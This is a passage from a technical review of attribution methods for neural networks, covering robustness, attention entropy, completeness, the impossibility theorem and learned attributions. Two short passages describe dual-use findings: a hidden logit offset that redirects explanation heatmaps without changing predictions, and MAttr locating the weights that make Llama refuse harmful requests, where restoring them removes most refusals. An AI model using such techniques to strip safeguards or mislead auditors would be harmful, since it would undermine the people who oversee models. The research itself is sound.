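where $\lambda_{\max}(G_x)$ is the largest curvature in the inputs, in an approximation built from first derivatives, and $c$ measures the strength of the network's activations relative to their sensitivity. A higher learning rate therefore lowers the bound, provided that $c$ does not fall. Mehrpanah and colleagues assume this, and support it with a small three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The result also assumes that training is close to convergence, and it describes an average trend, so a particular network trained at a higher rate may still have higher curvature.

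The approximation drops the second derivatives of the logits. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that these hardly matter when the model is confident, and cite evidence that the rest of the curvature dominates. But the rest contains the Jacobian of the final softmax, which also vanishes as confidence grows, so confidence alone does not justify dropping the second derivatives. They also explain log-probabilities, while AttnLRP and LTP explain logits. For a logit, the dropped second derivative is the whole curvature, so the proposition doesn't cover logit explanations.

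To test the idea, they trained image classifiers from scratch and searched for the small change to each image that most altered the direction of its explanation. They measured sensitivity by scaling the explanations before and after the change to length 1, taking the distance between them, and subtracting a tiny penalty for changing the prediction. This score ranges from about 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal. The table shows the results for plain gradients on Imagenette, a ten-class image dataset.

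| Model | Accuracy, base rate | Sensitivity, base rate | Accuracy, high rate | Sensitivity, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 77% | 0.61 | 83% | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 67% | 0.11 | 73% | 0.07 |

The gain is large for the convolutional network and modest for the transformer, which was much steadier to begin with. The transformer needed a lower rate for its final classifier because a single high rate made training diverge.

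A high learning rate helps integrated gradients less consistently than plain gradients. With ViT-Tiny, a smaller transformer, it cut the sensitivity of plain gradients on CIFAR-10 from 0.29 to 0.15 but left integrated gradients at about 0.1. On STL-10, which has little training data, the sensitivity of integrated gradients rose from 0.39 to 0.47.

### Entropy and attention maps

Attention-based attribution instead uses the attention weights themselves as scores, either from one layer or combined across several. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that entropy limits the robustness of such explanations. Entropy, $-\sum_j s_j \ln s_j$, measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is zero when one token gets all the attention and highest when all tokens get equal weight.

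The proof considers the lowest entropy that an attention layer can reach under attack. A high minimum rules out concentrated attention, which reduces the maximum distance between two possible attention maps. With two tokens and no minimum entropy, an attack could move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the entropy must stay above 0.5, the most extreme weights are about (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which are 0.85 apart, and if attention must be uniform, the distance is 0.

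Training with a high learning rate reduces curvature, but it also enlarges the matrices that produce queries and keys, which spreads out the attention scores. According to a bound by Zhai and colleagues (2023), the lowest reachable entropy then falls exponentially. Attention maps can therefore change more in response to small input changes.

The proof limits the total change in attention, but not the change per unit of input change. Low entropy allows a large total change, but a small edit may not be enough to cause it. For example, a head with scores (10, 0, 0) has very low entropy, yet raising the first score by 0.1 changes the corresponding attention weight by less than 0.00001.

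### Replacing the softmax with kernel attention

To check whether the softmax's normalisation causes the problem, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained transformers with unnormalised kernel attention. This attention passes the queries and keys through a function $\phi$ and uses the product $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$ as the attention weight. The weights need not sum to one, so one can rise without forcing the others down. For $\phi$ they used GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers.

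The table gives the sensitivity of five attention-based explanations on Imagenette, with 500 images per setting. Rollout and flow both trace attention through successive layers.

| Explanation | Softmax, base rate | Softmax, high rate | Kernel, base rate | Kernel, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's weights | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Mean over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
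| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Weights combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax attention, the high learning rate made four of the five explanations less robust. Average entropy fell from 5.26 (almost the maximum of 5.27) to 5.03, as expected from the argument. With kernel attention, three explanations became more robust, and only the one that uses gradients got worse.

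This supports the claim that the gain from training can return without normalisation, but kernel attention did not produce the most robust explanations. Even after the improvement, four of the five were more sensitive than in the softmax model at its base rate. (The paper labels the softmax model inconsistently, as ViT-B/16 and as ViT-Tiny, so the two halves of the table may not describe models of the same size.)

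The results are less clear on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, the high learning rate reduced the sensitivity of the softmax model's last-layer weights from 0.91 to 0.00. All seven softmax models trained on that dataset had an average entropy within 0.0001 of the maximum, yet the sensitivity of their last-layer weights ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Average entropy on ordinary images is evidently a poor predictor of the lowest entropy an attack can reach. On STL-10, the high rate made four of the five explanations worse even with kernel attention. Mehrpanah and colleagues put this down to the shortage of data.

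The choice of $\phi$ also matters. With ReLU, softplus and other alternatives to GELU, less uniform attention again went with higher sensitivity. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore present kernel attention as a test of their explanation, not a finished remedy. Kernel attention also requires training a new model, since the weights of existing softmax models don't work with it.

GELU kernel attention has another advantage for attribution, which they do not discuss. GELU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 and returns zero at zero, so the ratio rule that LTP uses for the SiLU also works here. With those multipliers held fixed and no learned constants, each head is a sum of products of three linear functions, so dividing its gradient by three makes the attributions sum exactly to its output. There is no longer a default of $1/N$, so completeness does not conflict with bounded factors.

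### From attention maps to relevance

The entropy result covers explanations that consist of attention weights. AttnLRP, LTP and GIM use the weights to calculate derivatives, then combine these with values, queries and keys. The proof includes none of these steps. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that entropy also affects gradients that pass through attention, but in their own softmax transformer such gradients became more robust with a high learning rate. CP-LRP is closer to the case they analyse because it multiplies values by the attention weights. If an attack shifts those weights, the relevance shares also shift, although relevance that travels through the residual stream should soften the effect.

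In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured the max-sensitivity of AttnLRP on 1,000 images, with three small perturbations of each. AttnLRP has no result for ResNet-50 because that network has no attention.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.905 | 3.291 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.887 | 1.110 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.926 |
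| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.699 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.090 |

Gradient times input and AttnLRP both use the exact derivative of the softmax, so their softmax factors have the same bounds. But gradient times input is more than three times as sensitive to small input changes. The difference must come from elsewhere in the network, probably from how AttnLRP treats normalisation layers and products.

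Integrated gradients is also much steadier than gradient times input on the transformer, and Mehrpanah and colleagues found the same on their own transformer (0.04 against 0.10). AttnLRP's small lead over integrated gradients is less certain, because it comes from a single run and the significance tests didn't include AttnLRP. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, does better than both. This fits a theoretical result reported in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that smoothing an explanation lowers its max-sensitivity.

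Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of all scores before measuring. A score that flips from 3 to −3 then counts as unchanged, so the figures would not show the sign reversals that a poor softmax rule can produce. Comparable figures for CP-LRP and GIM are hard to find and may not exist.

The benchmark also shows that unbounded factors harm finished explanations. Grad-CAM++ makes heatmaps by weighting a layer's features with a ratio of higher derivatives. The ratio's divisor can come close to zero, as can the divisor in a rescaled softmax rule. In a separate run on 100 images with ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a median sensitivity of 2.0 and a worst of 523. The simpler Grad-CAM, which averages gradients without that division, had a median of 0.24. Avoiding near-zero divisors removes one source of instability, but the model's own gradients and attention weights still change with the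 input.

### Robust and uninformative

Attention rollout has by far the lowest sensitivity in the table, but its maps are nearly flat. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point and 83% for AttnLRP. Mehrpanah and colleagues found a more extreme case when they replaced the activation functions of a trained ResNet-50. The network's gradient explanations reached a sensitivity of 0.00, but its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

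Scores must vary somewhat to reflect the model. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about a path method that uses gradients to assign credit to each feature. Those gradients make the scores less stable, but they also carry the information that distinguishes features.

An explanation that gives every input a score of 1, whatever the model and the input, has a max-sensitivity of zero, even when its scores don't match the model's behavior. Infidelity, a faithfulness measure from the same 2019 paper as max-sensitivity, can reveal the mismatch. It is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output will change when the inputs change. For the linear model $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, the constant scores predict that lowering any input by 1 will lower the output by 1. The true drops are 2, −1 and 0.5, so the infidelity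 over these three changes is 1.75. The model's weights, (2, −1, 0.5), are also constant across inputs, but they predict every change correctly, so their infidelity is zero.

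## What is a correct sum worth?

The weights (2, −1, 0.5) predict every change in the three-input model's output, but they add up to 1.5, while the output at (3, 1, 4) is 7. Multiplying each weight by its input gives the shares 6, −1 and 2, which add up to 7. Both lists describe the model correctly, but only the shares are complete. Whether the scores need to add up to the output depends on what the user wants to do with them.

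### What a known total makes possible

Users can add scores that share a unit. In the example, the first two inputs together account for 5 of the 7 units, which a ranking could not show. Such sums matter because a word often consists of several tokens and a circuit of many components.

A known total also exposes errors. Ali and colleagues located the faults of gradient times input by comparing the relevance on either side of each component. This check needs no interventions on the model and no human labels. It also identifies the component at fault, whereas a poor result in a removal test shows only that something is wrong.

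Sensitivity requires that if changing a single feature alters the output, that feature gets a non-zero score. Completeness also guarantees this, but only if unchanged features score zero, as they do under integrated gradients. Otherwise, the credit could go to a feature that never changed.

### The relevance that normalisation removes

Layer normalisation is the strongest reason for checking the total relevance. The formula of Ali and colleagues shows that the tangent at the observed input passes on almost none of it. The tangent's bias absorbs 99% when the variance of the inputs is 99 times $\epsilon$, the constant in the divisor, and more when the variance is larger. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only a thousandth of a percent gets through. In BERT-type models, the residual stream passes through these layers, so nearly all relevance would disappear at the first one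 it reached. In Llama models, normalisation comes at the entrance to each block, so relevance could still travel down the residual stream, but hardly any would pass through a block.

Normalising the inputs (3, 0, −3) gives a first output of 1.225. The table shows what the repair does to the individual scores for this output. It compares the tangent with the fixed divisor that Ali and colleagues use instead.

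| | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at the observed input | 0.204 | 0 | −0.204 | 0 |
| Fixed divisor | 0.816 | 0 | 0.408 | 1.225 |
| Drop in output when this input alone becomes zero | 0.518 | 0 | −0.189 | 0.328 |

The fixed divisor gives the right total, which equals the drop in output when all three inputs are set to zero. But it credits the third input with 0.408, even though setting that input alone to zero would raise the output. The tangent correctly gives the third input a negative credit, but its credits sum to zero.

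The repair clearly helps in real models. Holding the divisor constant accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement that Ali and colleagues measured in their activation test, and GIM became much less faithful when Edin and colleagues removed this change. The missing total pointed to the right layer, but experiments were needed to show that the new shares were better, because other rules could also have restored the total.

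### Relevance that belongs to positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers use positional encodings to represent each token's position. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding at the input. Others, including Llama, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that LRP methods for transformers have overlooked positional encodings.

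If the model adds a position vector $P$ to a token embedding $E$, the relevance that arrives at the sum belongs partly to each. Their rule gives the position

$$R(P) = \frac{P}{P+E+\epsilon}\,R(P+E),$$

calculated separately for each coordinate. An explanation that counts only the token's part violates conservation. In three sizes of the image transformer DeiT, positions held 16.75% (Tiny), 22.39% (Small) and 9.22% (Base) of the relevance.

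This finding depends on what counts as an input. Ali and colleagues checked their sums using the combined vector of token and position, so no relevance was missing for this reason. The combined score may be enough for someone who wants to know which patch of an image mattered, but finding out whether the patch mattered for its content or its position requires separate scores for each.

For models that rotate queries and keys, Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation in each layer as an additional input and assign it part of the relevance. They then add each position's relevance to the score of the token at that position. The table gives the area under the activation curve for text models; higher values are better.

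| Model and data | AttnLRP | Positional relevance only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

The gains are small but consistent, and positional relevance alone does almost as well as AttnLRP or slightly better. On DeiT, the combined scores kept predictions more stable when the least relevant patches were removed first, by an average of 4.0 points for the predicted class. When the most relevant patches were removed first, they did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

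These gains are weak evidence that a correct sum is valuable. A rotation by a fixed angle is linear, so it passes all its relevance to the token if the method treats the angle as constant. Ignoring positions therefore had not broken conservation in the Llama models. The proof that the new rules conserve relevance also assumes that the underlying LRP method conserves it, but AttnLRP loses some relevance at every softmax.

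The final step discards negative relevance before adding up each token's score, so the result need not sum to the output anyway. This step seems to matter, because when Bakish and colleagues removed their separate, positive-only collection of relevance in each layer, the activation score on Llama 2 fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. The improvement over AttnLRP probably comes from using information that AttnLRP leaves out, rather than from a better total.

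### A complete rule that explains nothing

A rule that gives the whole output to the first token of every prompt and zero to all the others produces scores that always sum to the output. It never divides, so a near-zero denominator cannot make its scores blow up, yet it uses nothing about the model except its output.

The same rule can be complete relative to a baseline. In the three-input model, raising the second input from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 7 to 6. With the original input as the baseline, the rule assigns the entire change of −1 to the first input, even though that input did not change.

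Nobody would use such a rule, and defenders of completeness do not propose a correct sum as the only requirement. Integrated gradients satisfies other axioms, including sensitivity and implementation invariance. A stronger objection has to show that completeness can mislead even when combined with reasonable conditions.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make such an objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider methods that are linear and complete relative to a baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score must equal the score its function would receive alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

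In the theorem, a user wants to know how the model behaves near a particular input, such as whether a small increase in an applicant's income would raise or lower the predicted chance of a loan. The user sees only the attribution scores and must choose between the two answers.

The proof exploits the fact that a complete score depends on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far away. Take two models with a single input,

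$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x < 0.5,\\ 2 - x & \text{if } x \ge 0.5.\end{cases}$$

Both models return 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at the observed input $x=1$, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both. But at $x=1$ the first model is rising, with a derivative of 1, and the second is falling, with a derivative of −1. A user can therefore tell the models apart from the derivative but not from the score.

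Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features under two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a function of two linear pieces outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. Now take any test that uses the scores to choose between two local behaviours. Let its specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with one behaviour, and its sensitivity the lowest among models with the other. The theorem states that

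$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no test based on these scores can guarantee better results than guessing. But a test that uses the plain gradient can determine perfectly whether a model reacts to a small enough change in one feature.

These are worst-case guarantees, but the problem also appears on average. For the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and a suitable baseline, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets, using attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and whether the output depends on the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing. Local methods such as the gradient could do better on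 simple tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing, so giving up completeness did not help there.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which scores groups of features instead of single ones, loosely describes the theorem as showing that linear models cannot capture models with many linear pieces. But the counterexamples need only two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood, and the result does not apply to the gradient, even though the gradient is itself a linear description. The paper also criticizes the theorem as purely negative. That is mostly fair, though Bilodeau and colleagues do recommend defining the task and querying the model repeatedly as an alternative.

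The theorem does not show that complete scores are false. In the two-model example, a score of 1 is exactly how much the output at $x=1$ exceeds the output at the baseline, but it would be a mistake to read it as the effect of small changes. As Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge, trained networks may also be more regular than the worst case. The theorem does not support any particular incomplete method either. AttnLRP and LTP fall outside its scope because they lose part of the sum at the softmax, but that loss does not make their scores informative.

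### Learned scores without a meaningful total

A paper from September 2026 gives up both completeness and linearity. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores directly for the task of finding important components. (Arora also led the RelP study of Llama's neurons.) Their method, MAttr, starts with a score of zero for every component. At each training step it does the following:

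1. It draws a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. It converts the scores $s_i$ into mask values $\sigma(s_i + c)$ between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ is the constant that makes the values total $k$.
3. It runs the model with each component's activation mixed with its activation from a different prompt. A mask value of 1 keeps the original, and 0 replaces it.
4. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the masked model better reproduces the original behaviour.

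Because $k$ varies, training produces one ordering that should work for circuits of any size.

The scores cannot be complete in any useful sense. Adding 5 to all of them lowers $c$ by 5 and leaves every mask value unchanged, so their total is arbitrary. With ordinary gradient descent, the total stays at exactly zero. The scores are not linear either. When there is only one component to score, its mask value must be $k$ whatever its score is, so the score never moves from zero. Linearity would then force every score to be zero.

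On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, MAttr leads the public ranking for circuits made of connections, with an average circuit performance ratio of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Because overshooting raises that ratio, Arora and colleagues add a measure called compactness, which records how often circuits of different sizes still favor the correct answer and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, MAttr is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on component type. Drawing small values of $k$ more often puts MAttr ahead but somewhat worsens its performance ratio.

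They also used MAttr to find which weights make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. Restoring the 1% of weights chosen with MAttr to their values before instruction training removed most refusals, and the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. The score fell to 47.5 when they instead chose the 1% with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path.

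These results show that a method can find important components without a meaningful total, but not that abandoning the total caused the improvement. MAttr is also trained on what the benchmark measures, while integrated gradients follows a fixed formula. Arora and colleagues prove that MAttr's expected scores after one step of ordinary gradient descent are close to a weighted form of integrated gradients with the mean subtracted. After that subtraction, the scores no longer add up to a meaningful total, but their ranking is unchanged, so a benchmark that uses only the ranking gives the same result.

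Arora and colleagues' treatment of integrated gradients supports the same conclusion. For internal components, researchers often multiply the average gradient by the total change in activation. The exact version, conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step. Only conductance gives the correct sum in general, but Arora and colleagues found that the two methods agree closely on this benchmark.

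Unlike the other methods, MAttr learns one ordering for a whole dataset, so it cannot be used to explain a single prompt or measure how much each token contributed to a particular logit.

### Choosing the quantity to divide

Attributions can sum exactly to the wrong quantity. In the earlier example with logits (10, 5, 2), adding 100 to every logit leaves all three probabilities unchanged, but a complete attribution of the first logit must then distribute 110 units instead of 10.

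Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed that such an addition can redirect an explanation. To the logit of every class in VGG19, an image classifier, they added ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. This quantity varied from image to image but was the same for every class, so the predictions did not change.

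Grad-CAM heatmaps based on the logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the image showed a football, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added connection, because the connection does not affect the loss. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could modify a public model in this way without anyone noticing from its outputs, and that a similar offset might arise by accident.

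They tested neither a language model nor LRP, but the same argument applies to LTP. Adding the same vector to every row of a language model's output matrix shifts all the logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but LTP then starts from a different vector and produces different scores.

Jantsch and colleagues still have a good reason to explain logits, which is the vanishing gradient at the final softmax. They accept that LTP therefore misses components that suppress rival tokens. Suppose a component lowers the only rival's logit from 7 to 5 while the correct token's logit stays at 5. The correct token's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.50, but LTP gives the component no credit.

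A logit difference avoids both problems. Any amount added to all logits cancels, and lowering a competing logit counts as a contribution. The grammar test of Arras and colleagues and the circuit benchmark both use a logit difference. It works well when there is one obvious alternative to the target output.

For open-ended text, the softmax derivative suggests how to combine many rivals. If $p_c$ is the probability of the chosen token and $z_c$ its logit, then

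$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c(1-p_c)\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{k\neq c} w_k\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right), \qquad w_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}.$$

The factor in front causes the vanishing gradient, but it is the same for every input and component, so removing it doesn't affect their ranking. This leaves the gradient of the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, which compares the chosen token with a weighted average of the other tokens.

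LTP could use this comparison by subtracting the weighted average of the rivals' output rows from the target's row. In the example with logits (10, 5, 2), it would then divide 10 − 4.86 = 5.14, which would stay the same if 100 were added to every logit. This is still 0.19 more than the true log-odds of 4.95. Jantsch and colleagues leave the attribution of probabilities to future work, so there is no evidence yet on whether using this target would identify the components that LTP misses. IG-Lens divides the probability itself, but among layers rather than inputs.

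### Reporting the missing share

An incomplete attribution is easier to interpret when its developers publish how much is lost. Jantsch and colleagues report that in LTP the softmax biases absorb about 2.3% per layer and the final total differs from the logit by about 73% of the logit's size. A user who knows this can still rank tokens with LTP, but will not treat its scores as a full account of the logit.

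Rescaling hides the same loss. Suppose the logit is 10 and three tokens receive raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2, a total of 2.7. Multiplying each score by 3.7 gives about 7.4, 1.9 and 0.7, which add up to 10. The ranking is the same, but rescaling credits the first token with 7.4 units when the method traced only 2.0 to it. Rescaling assumes that every token lost the same proportion of its relevance, which is unlikely when their information took different routes through the network.

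Calling the missing part a bias is more transparent, provided the developers state its size. Achtibat and colleagues may reasonably count it as preserved, but a user needs to know whether it accounts for 3% or 73% of the output. Developers should report the size for each layer as well as in total, because gains and losses can cancel across layers.
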